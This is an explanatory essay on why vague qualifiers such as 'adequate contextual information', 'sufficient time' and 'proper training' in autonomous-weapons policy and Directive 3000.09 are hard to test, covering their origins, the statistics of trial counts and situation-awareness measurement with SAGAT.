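# Vague qualifiers in rules on autonomous weapons: adequate context, sufficient time and proper training, and why they are hard to test

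## Where the phrases come from and what they were meant to do

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without intervention by a human operator. Governments have been discussing since 2014 whether to restrict such weapons, and much of the discussion concerns what the people who use them must still know and do. Policies and draft rules tend to describe this in three phrases, saying that the people in charge should have adequate information about the context of an attack, sufficient time to deliberate, and proper training.

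Adequate, sufficient and proper are qualifiers, words that set a standard without stating a threshold, so an engineer who has to build a weapon to meet them has little guidance. Adequate information might be a live picture of the target area or a map made that morning. Sufficient time might be ten seconds or ten minutes, and proper training might be a week's course or a year's (the figures are illustrative). Two design teams could build very different weapons under the same qualifier and both report that they had complied.

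Philosophers, campaigners and policy analysts wrote the phrases between 2012 and 2016, in an argument about what a human being has to contribute to a lawful attack. The phrases did not start out as engineering requirements.

### The weapons, the talks and the law

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains that after a person activates one of these weapons, its sensors measure heat, shape, speed or some other signal. The weapon applies force when the readings match a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. This doesn't require artificial intelligence, and mines and some of the guns that shoot down incoming missiles already work this way. Because the profile is general, the person who switches the weapon on may not know precisely what it will strike, or when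 and where, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains. People therefore have to exercise judgement before activation, or through a supervisor who can still step in. According to the ICRC, almost all the systems now in use have such a supervisor.

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a new measure (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). Informal meetings began in May 2014. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took over in November 2017 and held the first formal meeting that month (*UN panel agrees to move ahead with debate on 'killer robots'*, 2017). Between 2024 and 2026 the group drafted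 elements of a possible instrument, and in November 2026 the CCW's review conference gave it two more years to develop one. The conference did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, but *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief as saying that the path to one is still open.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already applies to these weapons, and three of its rules matter most here. The rule of distinction requires attackers to distinguish combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. In *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), the British campaign group Article 36 illustrated the difficulty with a munition that searches an area for the heat of a vehicle engine and could mistake a tractor or a school bus for an armoured vehicle. The rule of proportionality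 forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A commander could not, for example, strike one parked army truck if the strike was expected to bring down an occupied block of flats. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to spare civilians, so a commander who could destroy a depot with either one guided bomb or carpet bombing must use the guided bomb.

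The law of armed conflict already uses vague qualifiers such as "excessive" and "feasible". Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) acknowledges in a note on proportionality that nobody can explain where the tipping point in the balance lies, because finding it takes a moral judgement. Lawyers used to such terms would have found nothing odd in "adequate information".

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires each state party to determine whether international law would forbid the use of every new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. If a treaty demanded sufficient time for deliberation, reviewers would have to decide whether a particular weapon, with its screens and delays, allowed it. The campaign group Article 36, which shares the provision's name, reported in 2013 that Britain carried out such reviews but did not publish them.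 That practice would leave outsiders unable to see how the reviewers had interpreted the rule.

### Who wrote what

*On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) contains all three demands. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued for a prohibition on the ground that nobody may delegate the decision to kill to an automated process. He anticipated that people could easily evade it by keeping a human somewhere in the process, so he added that the decision-maker must have "sufficient time to be deliberative", be "suitably trained and well informed", and answer for the result. He aimed these conditions at designers as well as commanders, and wrote that building a system that makes hurried and ill-informed decisions more likely was itself irresponsible.

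Article 36 came to the question through British policy. A minister had told the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control, while a Ministry of Defence doctrine note held that an unmanned aircraft firing based on its own sensors could be entirely legal. In *Killer Robots*, the group asked the government to define control and proposed the standard of "meaningful human control over individual attacks", meaning that people should keep more than nominal control over each attack. It listed requirements under three headings: information, action and accountability. The information requirements were "adequate contextual information on the target area", the reasons why anyone or anything had suggested an object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that place.

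The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a network of researchers that Asaro had helped to found, presented a stricter version at the first CCW meeting in May 2014. Its *Technical statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control* (2014) listed minimum conditions for whoever commands or operates the weapon. That person must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the place under attack and be able to respond to changes since the attack was planned. They must also take an active mental part in the attack, have "sufficient time for deliberation" on the target and the likely side effects, and be able to stop the attack quickly. ICRAC's chair, Sharkey, later set these out as five necessary conditions in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*. Sharkey took the demand for time from psychology. Deliberate reasoning uses attention and memory,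 and stress or hurry easily disrupts it, leaving people with fast automatic reasoning that suppresses doubt and favours whatever a computer suggests. Neither list has a condition on training.

Training reappeared in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), written for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Horowitz and Scharre compared what advocates had said with how armed forces used weapons at the time, and identified three components of meaningful human control. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. Second, they have sufficient information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. Third, the weapon has been designed and tested, and the operators properly trained, so that control over it is effective.

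Two papers of April 2016, both of which Richard Moyes of Article 36 worked on, share a fourth formulation. In *Key elements of meaningful human control*, Article 36 asked for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement and action with a potential for timely intervention, and accountability "to a certain standard". *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) gives much the same list and adds that "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the context. It mentions training among the things that armed forces settle before a war begins, but sets no standard for it.

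| Source | Information | Time | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asaro (2012) | "well informed" | "sufficient time to be deliberative" | "suitably trained" |
| Article 36 (2013) | "adequate contextual information on the target area" | no separate condition | none |
| ICRAC (2014) and Sharkey | "full contextual and situational awareness" | "sufficient time for deliberation" | none |
| Horowitz and Scharre (2015) | "sufficient information" to ensure lawfulness | no separate condition | "properly trained" |
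| Article 36 (2016) | "accurate information" on aim, technology and context | "timely human judgement and action" | not a key element |
| Roff and Moyes (2016) | "accurate information" on aim, technology and context | "timely human action" | part of pre-war preparation, no standard |

"Adequate" comes from Article 36, "sufficient time" from Asaro and ICRAC, and "properly trained" from Horowitz and Scharre, so the three phrases were not drawn from a single negotiated text. None of the sources in the table gives a number for any of them.

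Among the adjectives, only ICRAC's "full" implies a threshold. Horowitz and Scharre objected that no army could meet it. Since at least the invention of the catapult, people have fought without perfect, real-time knowledge of the target area and have used weapons they could not recall after launch. They argued that a definition of control that has hardly ever held in war does little to show what autonomy changes. They preferred Article 36's "adequate", which they explained as enough information about the target, the weapon and the context for a person to make an informed decision about lawfulness. Their objection is a good argument against making "full" a legal minimum, but their explanation of "adequate" specifies only the purpose of the information, not how much a designer must provide.

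They also left out time, and their examples suggest this was because a fixed minimum for deliberation would have ruled out weapons and practices that few people objected to. A fighter pilot may have seconds to decide whether to fire, and a soldier entering a room may have fractions of a second. At least 30 countries had defensive systems for attacks that may come too fast for people to respond to. Asaro and ICRAC were thinking instead of an operator approving targets that a computer proposes, where the demand for time is much harder to do without.

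### The person with the button

Despite their differences, Asaro, Article 36, and Horowitz and Scharre all wanted to rule out an operator who only presses a button. Asaro imagined a poorly trained person at a screen, verifying a stream of designated targets and pressing a button to authorise each attack. Without time or information, such a person may be no better than an automaton. Article 36 described someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, knowing nothing else, and Horowitz and Scharre used a light bulb in a room to make the same point. Article 36 (2015) told British parliamentarians that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to.

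Each qualifier rules out one way an operator's control can be a sham. Requiring information excludes an operator who sees only the light, requiring time excludes one who has to keep pace with the stream, and requiring training excludes one who does not understand what the machine can get wrong. The words work well for this purpose, because hardly anyone would call the light-bulb operator adequately informed. At the other end of the scale, Horowitz and Scharre's ideal case of control is a person killing an enemy with a sword. The words help much less with real weapons, which fall between these two cases.

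These phrases are hard to apply even to a routine bombing mission. In the ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapons* (2018), Ekelhof followed an F-16 pilot sent to strike a military compound with satellite-guided bombs on a rainy, overcast night. Planners, lawyers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot flies to the release area, will typically not see the compound, and presses the switch when the aircraft's computer indicates the moment. The pilot does not gather intelligence or carry out a legal analysis. Ekelhof found that one could argue either way about whether the pilot is in control, because the pilot presses a button on a computer's cue but expects a particular effect on a known target. She concluded that control is spread over many people at different stages, and that looking only at the operator misses most of it. Horowitz and Scharre also allowed for this, since they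 did not require everyone in the chain to have the complete picture. An engineer who reads "adequate contextual information" therefore has to establish who needs the information before deciding how much is adequate.

### A term with its content still to come

Article 36 never presented its wording as finished. For the 2014 meeting, the group asked delegates to reaffirm "meaningful (or sufficient or appropriate) human control", and Article 36 (2014) listed significant, proper and necessary as further alternatives. Leaving the wording open made sense at a first meeting, where the aim was to get states to accept that some real degree of control was necessary before they argued about the degree. This largely succeeded. Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* reported that meaningful human control had emerged as the main common ground, while the ICRC's *Autonomous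 weapons* (2014) recorded "less clarity" about what it consisted of.

Critics objected to the adjective "meaningful". Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition, the term risked being only a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Article 36 replied in 2016 that any other adjective would be just as vague until states worked out what kind of control they required, and that the word served mainly to show where they had to do this work. In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), the group called the term a "placeholder" and said that "sufficient", "adequate" or "necessary" could replace it. It did see slight differences between the words, since "meaningful" brings in concerns about human dignity and "sufficient" suggests a bare minimum. Whichever word states chose, they would still have to decide the limits of the control.

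That position is candid but slightly awkward, because in 2013 Article 36 had faulted British doctrine for giving no guidance on how to limit targets and surroundings so that an attack stays under meaningful control. Its own papers went somewhat further by naming things that can be measured. Article 36 argued that, in environments of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer period of independent operation mean less control, but it did not specify a limit for either. Roff and Moyes thought that where to set such limits would be a political decision, not a purely technical one.

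The 2017 paper tried to turn the placeholder into guidance for legal reviews. Reviewers would ask, among other things, whether the area and period in which the weapon may apply force are "sufficiently constrained" for a commander to judge the consequences, and whether the commander can have "sufficient information" about when and where that force might fall. The definition therefore repeats the word that needed defining. Article 36 acknowledged that the framework drew no clear line between sufficient and insufficient control, because the tests affect one another. A weapon with a broad target profile, which many kinds of object could match, may need a smaller area and a shorter running time than a weapon with a narrow profile. A single numerical limit for both would be too loose for one or too tight for the other.

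## What a requirement needs before it can be tested

An engineer can test a requirement only if its author has settled five things: what to measure, under what conditions, what score passes, how confident the tester must be in the result, and who judges the evidence. If the author leaves one out, the engineer has to decide it.

A procurement office might require that the command to call off an attack stop it within two seconds in at least 99% of attempts, at any range up to 20 kilometres, in heavy rain and under a stated strength of radio jamming. The developer might also have to show this with 95% confidence, in trials that an independent test agency runs and scores (all these figures are illustrative). People could still object that two seconds is too long or the jamming too weak, but they would have little room to disagree about whether the weapon passed.

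The 99% is the standard the weapon must meet, and the 95% is how strong the evidence for that must be, which means that a weapon falling short of 99% should have no more than a 5% chance of passing the trials.

| Part | Abort command (illustrative) | "Adequate information" about the context |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Time from command to stopped attack | Missing: perhaps the age of the picture, its sharpness, or what the operator understood |
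| Conditions | Up to 20 km, heavy rain, stated jamming | Missing |
| Threshold | Two seconds, in at least 99% of attempts | "Adequate" stands where the threshold should be |
| Confidence | 95% | Missing |
| Who judges | An independent test agency | Missing; in practice, usually the state that wants the weapon |

The most serious gap is the failure to name the quantity being measured, because nobody can set a threshold without one. In 2018 the Geneva expert group recorded the view that an operator needs "sufficient and reliable information" to make conscious decisions and comply with the law. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes that passage and then divides knowledge into its traditional components of accuracy, belief and justification. A soldier may correctly identify someone as a civilian but not believe it, because the soldier no longer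 trusts the channel that supplied the intelligence. A soldier may also be right by luck, if the only evidence is that Médecins Sans Frontières was treating the person, because its doctors treat fighters too.

A tester would measure accuracy, belief and justification in different ways. They would check accuracy by comparing the display with what was on the ground, belief by questioning the operator, and justification by tracing where the evidence came from and how often that source has been right. A weapon could do well on one and badly on another, and a designer can't tell from the phrase "adequate information" which of them counts.

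### Four faults that people call vagueness

People who call a phrase vague may mean any of four faults. Adding a number fixes only some of them.

A word has borderline cases when everyone agrees about the clear examples but nothing settles the ones in between. A tenth of a second is a "short" delay and an hour is not, but nobody can say exactly when a delay stops being short. Setting a numerical limit solves this problem. The limit will look arbitrary, since a weapon that takes 2.1 seconds to stop is hardly worse than one that takes 2.0, but people can still follow it, as drivers do with speed limits. If the unclear word names a category, a sharper definition can solve the problem instead. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which merges sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's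 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticizes the use of "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" as if they meant the same thing. Officials could settle both points by redrafting the definitions.

Missing parameters are a different problem. "Adequate" is incomplete until the rule's author specifies for what, for whom and when. An aerial image that shows objects half a metre across (an illustrative figure) may be adequate for finding a bridge but useless for telling whether a man standing on it has a rifle or a shovel. A number alone does not help, and it can do harm, because "half-metre resolution" looks like a finished requirement. The author first has to name the task, such as telling a lorry from an ambulance at the moment of release, and can then easily add a meaningful number.

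Some words require a value judgement, which no instrument can measure. Software can estimate how many people are inside a building, and a tester can check the estimate against a count. But neither the software nor the tester can measure whether killing them would be excessive in relation to the military gain. A treaty could set a ceiling of three expected civilian deaths per attack (again an illustrative figure), and testers could then check a weapon's estimates against it. But this rule would differ from proportionality, because it would allow three deaths for a trivial gain and forbid a fourth even when the attack would save a town. The drafters would have made the value judgement years earlier, without knowing the circumstances of the attack.

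A requirement can name the person who must make a value judgement, the facts that person must have, and the record they must leave. An inspector can check all three. The Pentagon put this work off when it revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not provide them, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

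The last fault is that a requirement can depend on circumstances nobody can know at design time. The designer of a drone that circles until it finds a target cannot know whether a commander will send it over open desert or beside a market, so no single fixed limit on area and running time will suit every use. The designer can partly solve this by having the commander enter an area and a running time before launch. Testers can then check that the weapon stays within those limits across the whole range of permitted values. This makes the limit testable, but choosing the values remains a matter of judgement.

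### Directive 3000.09

American policy on autonomous weapons contains several of these faults within a few lines of each other. The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and replaced it on 25 January 2023 with a new version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023), which thought the policy inadequate, found that the new version did not radically change the old one.

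In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days to update the directive again and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, no revised version had come out by late September, so the January 2023 text was still in force. Congress may also write similar wording into law. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee approved a defence bill on 10 June with rules on autonomous weapons that stress human judgement.

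Under the directive's best-known clause, developers must build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "levels" suggests a scale, but the directive does not provide one, nor does it state conditions, a threshold or a degree of confidence. The clause also requires only that the design allow judgement, so a weapon could satisfy it even if its operators never exercised any.

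The clause has all four faults. Some levels of judgement are borderline, and the wording does not specify what the level must be appropriate for. The human's judgement is partly about values, and the right level depends on a battlefield that the designer has not seen. Counting the operator's approvals would not solve these problems, because an operator who only presses a button would score perfectly.

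The clause on testing is more specific. Developers must put the hardware and software through rigorous checks and then through realistic developmental and operational testing. In operational testing, the intended users try the system in realistic conditions to see whether it does its job. The tests have to show that the weapon works as anticipated against an opponent who adapts, and that it completes its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must break off or ask the operator for further input.

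This clause specifies a quantity, how closely the weapon's actions match the commander's intent, and outlines the conditions, but it sets no threshold. The Federation of American Scientists, summarising the 2012 version, quoted its aim "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures", and "minimize" sets no acceptable level. A programme office can fix this by adding a figure, but it can't do the same for "appropriate levels of human judgment" until somebody decides what the figure would measure.

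The directive requires the department to establish training, doctrine and tactics for each system. An auditor could check the training in an afternoon by asking for the manual and the course schedule. That would show that a course exists, which is only a proxy for whether the operators are competent. So the training clause is the easiest of the three to verify, but verifying it reveals the least about how people will perform. Garamone (2023), writing for the department in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reported that the 2023 version also kept a duty on commanders and operators to act with "appropriate care", which is another qualifier without a measure.

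It can be reasonable to write a directive this way. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) explain in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* that governments keep policies general so that they still apply when circumstances change, and because some matters are too technical for the people who write policy. More specialised bodies then turn the policy into working rules. A directive that covers both a sentry gun and a cruise missile probably shouldn't fix a number of seconds for either, but it matters whether somebody further down does.

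Little about this is public. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. The June memorandum told officials to submit standard test methods within 120 days and defined reliability as a system's ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". That definition is a sound template, but someone has to specify the required performance and the conditions for each weapon. The department's wider effort on responsible AI, which covers much more than weapons, is behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 29 of the 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

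Outsiders also cannot see how the department judges its own weapons. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reports that a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular system. Some secrecy makes sense, since an enemy who knew a weapon's failure rate in fog could wait for fog. But outsiders then cannot find out whether reviewers interpret "appropriate" the same way for two different weapons, or whether they put a number on it.

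### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose an office sets a numerical limit, requiring that the weapon strike the wrong kind of object in fewer than 1% of engagements. If the weapon then makes no mistakes in 30 trials, that is weak evidence that it meets the limit, even though 30 trials with expensive missiles would be costly.

Let p be the chance of failure in each trial, and suppose that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. This chance falls as p rises, and the usual cut-off for ruling out a higher p is 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, the bound is about 3/n for large n, a result known as the rule of three.

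If a weapon hits no wrong objects in 30 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is 9.5%. That result is consistent both with an excellent weapon and with one that hits the wrong object almost one time in ten.

| To show a failure rate below | Clean trials needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Showing a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials, and these figures assume no failures. To show a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the tester needs 473 trials if there is one failure and 628 if there are two. The tester also has to choose the test plan before starting, because adding trials until the result passes reduces the confidence below 95%.

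Short test campaigns can also fail weapons that meet the requirement. A weapon with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half of what the requirement permits, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. A developer who knows this will press for a looser threshold or a test plan that allows some failures. The second request is reasonable if the number of trials increases to match.

The requirement must also define what counts as one trial. For illustration, suppose that one in every thousand vehicles on a road is an ambulance, and that the weapon mistakes every ambulance for a military truck but makes no other errors. Its failure rate is 100% for ambulances but only 0.1% over all vehicles, which is well within the limit. If testers draw 299 vehicles at random, there is a 74% chance that the sample contains no ambulances and the weapon passes without an error. Protecting ambulances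 therefore takes a separate requirement, with its own trials.

The same reasoning applies to places and conditions. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather and five ways an enemy might behave make 60 combinations, an illustrative number that is modest for a real war. Showing a failure rate below 1% in each combination takes 60 × 299, or 17,940, trials without a failure. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes 179,700. Testers with only 299 trials could run about five per combination. If none failed, the results would support a claim about the average failure rate over that mix, but the five trials in any one combination would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 45% in that combination.

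Requiring zero failures in every combination would not work either. A weapon that fails once in a thousand trials, a tenth of the failure rate the requirement allows, would have practically no chance of completing 17,940 trials without a failure. Testers therefore have to allow some failures, run even more trials, or argue that results from one combination carry over to another. They can run many of the trials cheaply in simulation, but the results are only as good as the simulation's model of the world, which testers need to check against real trials.

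### When old trials stop counting

The calculation assumes that p stays the same throughout the trials and in wartime use. It also assumes that the trials are independent, but 299 flights over the same field at noon are closer to one independent trial than to 299. Both assumptions can easily fail for autonomous weapons, especially those that learn.

A software change can immediately break the first assumption, because the clean record applies only to the version that was tested. With conventional software, an engineer can sometimes show that a change to the radio module doesn't affect target recognition, and so keep the old target recognition results. This is much harder to show for a neural network, because retraining it on new images may change how it handles the old ones in ways nobody can see from the code. As an illustration, if a developer retrained the network every week and repeated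 the 299 trials each time, the year's total would be 15,548 trials for a single combination of terrain, weather and enemy. A weapon that kept learning in the field would be worse still, because it could drift away from the tested version without anyone issuing an update. Developers can prevent that by freezing the network before testing and keeping it frozen in use, but then the weapon no longer adapts as the enemy does.

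The directive partly addresses this. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), it requires a system to be tested again if the way it operates changes, including through machine learning. It is harder to decide which changes are large enough to require this. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approvals of counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, it bars the armed services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk. The trigger for a new safety review is therefore a qualifier, even though the memorandum gives a specific deadline for legal reviews, within ten days of receiving the required information.

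Avoiding pointless repeat reviews is sensible, and soldiers under attack by drones have a strong interest in it, but an unchanged weapon can become less reliable because the enemy has changed. Suppose a weapon works perfectly in 59 of the 60 combinations and always fails in the last. Its average failure rate in a balanced test is 1.7%. Once the enemy discovers the bad combination and arranges to fight in it, the rate is 100%, even though the software is unchanged. Random trials estimate the average, which is the wrong measure against an enemy who looks for weak points and chooses the worst case. Testers can hire people to play the enemy and look for failures. That finds faults that random trials would miss, but it gives no failure rate, because the tests are no longer a random sample.

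Somebody therefore has to keep counting failures after the weapon enters service. The GAO surveyed officials on ten American military AI projects, some of which identify targets. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of this. But without monitoring, a commander in the second year of a war would be relying on a failure rate measured before the war began.

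The Pentagon is now giving more weight to results from the field. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes an October 2026 letter from two officials describing a new programme in which "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which autonomous systems the department buys in quantity. Combat offers realism that test ranges lack, including an enemy who is really trying. But nobody controls the conditions, and the failures it reveals have already killed someone. In many strikes, nobody goes back to establish what the weapon hit, so some failures are never counted.

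## Adequate contextual information: what the operator is shown and what the operator understands

A person deciding whether to let a weapon attack needs to know what the target is, who and what is near it, what the weapon will do once active, and how old each of these facts is. "Adequate contextual information" could refer to any of these, so a designer has to split the phrase into parts before measuring anything. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* includes knowledge of both the weapon and its surroundings in awareness. It lists three ways to lose that awareness: the controller may not understand the system, may trust it too much, or may know too little about the place where it is operating.

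| What the operator must know about | What a tester can measure | What a tester can't |
|---|---|---|
| The target | How often the system's label matches the real object, for each type of object | Whether an unfamiliar person's behaviour shows hostile intent |
| The surroundings and civilians | The share of the people present that the display shows | Whether the expected harm to them would be excessive |
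| The weapon | How often operators correctly predict what it will do in a given scene | How it behaves in scenes nobody thought to test |
| The age of each item | Seconds between the observation and its appearance on the screen | What has changed since, in a real attack |

Even the measurable items can be misleading. A display could cover 95% of the ground around a target (an illustrative figure) and still miss many of the people there, because the other 5% is likely to lie under roofs and trees, where people shelter. A better requirement would specify how many of the people in a test village the display must show, including those indoors.

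The right limit on the age of the operator's picture depends on what might move. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second can be 84 metres away after a minute, anywhere in a circle of about 2.2 hectares. That area grows with the square of the time, so doubling the picture's age quadruples it. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 833 metres in the same minute, while a bridge stays where it is. A single limit in seconds would therefore be pointless for the bridge and probably too loose for the car.

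American test officials regularly face this problem. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), by analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses, notes that systems often have to maintain or improve "situational awareness" although no standard metric for it exists. Armies already list, for each operation, the facts about the enemy and the terrain that a commander most wants to know, and the paper suggests using that list. If testers know the truth about 50 such items, they can count how many the operators report, how many of the reports are right, and how long each takes to reach the people who need it. This gives nearly usable measures of coverage, error rate and delay, though nobody has validated the method yet. It also measures only what operators report, and an operator could pass on all 50 facts correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

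### Freezing the simulation

Mica Endsley, a human-factors engineer, divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. An operator watching a village might see a white van outside a house, understand that it is collecting wounded people, and predict that stretcher-bearers will cross the street in the next minute. An operator who misunderstands what is happening will usually also be wrong about what will happen next.

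Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), published in 1988, tests all three. Most of the work comes before the test, when analysts interview people who know the job, list the decisions it involves, and work out which facts, interpretations and forecasts each decision depends on. They then write questions to test whether the operator has these.

Operators then carry out a mission in a simulator. At a random moment, the tester freezes the simulation, blanks the screens, and asks a random selection of the questions, which the operators have to answer from memory. The mission then resumes, and some minutes later the tester freezes it again. The timing and the questions have to be random because operators who know what is coming will watch the things they expect to be asked about and neglect the rest.

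The tester scores each answer against what was true in the simulation when it froze. An answer within a set tolerance counts as correct, and a blank counts as wrong. The computer records where a truck is, but an expert or the author of the scenario usually has to supply the correct answer to "What is it doing there?"

Suppose an operator in a simulated test is supervising a munition that circles over a village. The commander has approved attacks on trucks carrying rockets. The display marks a clinic and shows four people unloading long crates from a truck at its north gate. It also gives the age of the picture, which is 20 seconds. A side panel lists the day's expected deliveries, including oxygen cylinders for the clinic, with half an hour allowed for unloading. The operator has seen the panel but doesn't connect it with the truck. The tester freezes the simulation and asks the operator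 six questions.

| Level | Question | Truth | Operator's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Where is the truck? | North gate of the clinic | North gate of the clinic | 1 |
| Perception | How many people are beside it? | Four | Four | 1 |
| Perception | How old is the picture? | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 1 |
| Comprehension | What is in the crates? | Oxygen cylinders | Rockets | 0 |
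| Comprehension | Has the commander approved this kind of target? | No | Yes | 0 |
| Projection | Where will the truck be in five minutes? | Still at the gate | On the road out of the village | 0 |

The display held every fact needed to answer the six questions, so a test of the display alone would give it 100%. The operator scored 50% and was about to approve an attack on a medical delivery. A combined score can hide such a failure. If the tester had asked 14 more questions about positions and numbers, and the operator had answered them all correctly, the total would have been 17 out of 20, or 85%. A requirement based on SAGAT therefore needs a separate pass mark for each level.

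The test also needs enough answers. Researchers comparing two displays have typically collected 30 to 60 answers per question for each display. If 24 out of 40 answers about the crates are correct, the score is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 74%. The tester could then move the delivery note onto the truck's icon, run the trials again and see whether the score rises. SAGAT is good at this kind of comparison, but it can't establish whether a given score, such as 60% or 90%, is adequate.

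### What the scores are worth

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) brings together 14 systematic reviews of how researchers measure situation awareness in different fields, covering 38 tools. Most of the tools have limited evidence behind them. SAGAT has the most evidence that it measures what it is supposed to, although users find it awkward.

*Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* describes two of Endsley's early experiments. One compared old and new aircraft electronics and found that the upgraded targeting system made it easier for operators to find enemy aircraft. The other compared people working with full automation, partial automation and none. Those who monitored the fully automated system understood the situation less well than the others. A supervisor of an autonomous weapon is in much the same position, and a better screen may not make up for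 having so little to do.

Critics question whether situation awareness predicts how well people do the job. Bakdash and colleagues (2021) at the US Army Research Laboratory pooled 678 results from 77 papers using ten different measures of awareness. The average correlation between awareness and performance was 0.26, so differences in awareness accounted for about 7% of the variation in performance (0.26 squared). Individual results could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. Some weak measures pulled the average down, but none of the ten had more than a roughly medium correlation with performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a later meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association. By either estimate, a high awareness score makes a good decision more likely but far from certain. A weapon's test plan therefore has to check operators' decisions as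 well as their knowledge.

The main practical objection to SAGAT is that it freezes the action. Testers can't do this in a live exercise with aircraft in the air, and operational testing is supposed to be realistic. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* compares SAGAT with SPAM. In SPAM, the simulation keeps running, operators accept a question when they have a quiet moment, and the tester times their correct answers. Both methods are reliable and predict performance about equally well, but both interrupt the task. The paper recommends adding short side-trials of less than a day to the main test, either in a simulator or in a simplified exercise where testers know the true state of everything on the ground.

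Most operational tests instead use questionnaires, which are cheap and don't interrupt the operator. In the most popular one, operators rate their own understanding and how far the task stretched their attention. Their ratings do not predict how well they answer factual questions. This is unsurprising, since operators don't know what they have missed. In the invented example, the operator would probably have reported excellent awareness. A finding in a test report that operators had adequate situation awareness may therefore mean only that they thought they did.

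Recent experiments with human-machine teams show how much the choice of questions matters. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), 66 volunteers supervised two unmanned ground vehicles in a simulator, taking over when a vehicle asked for help. The experimenters held one session before a training review and one after it. They paused each session five times to ask the volunteers what they perceived, what they understood and what they expected to happen next. The volunteers were 24 years old on average, had ordinary driving knowledge and received $20 each. The same design could easily be used to test operators of a weapon, but these volunteers' scores would be weak evidence of how trained soldiers would perform under fire.

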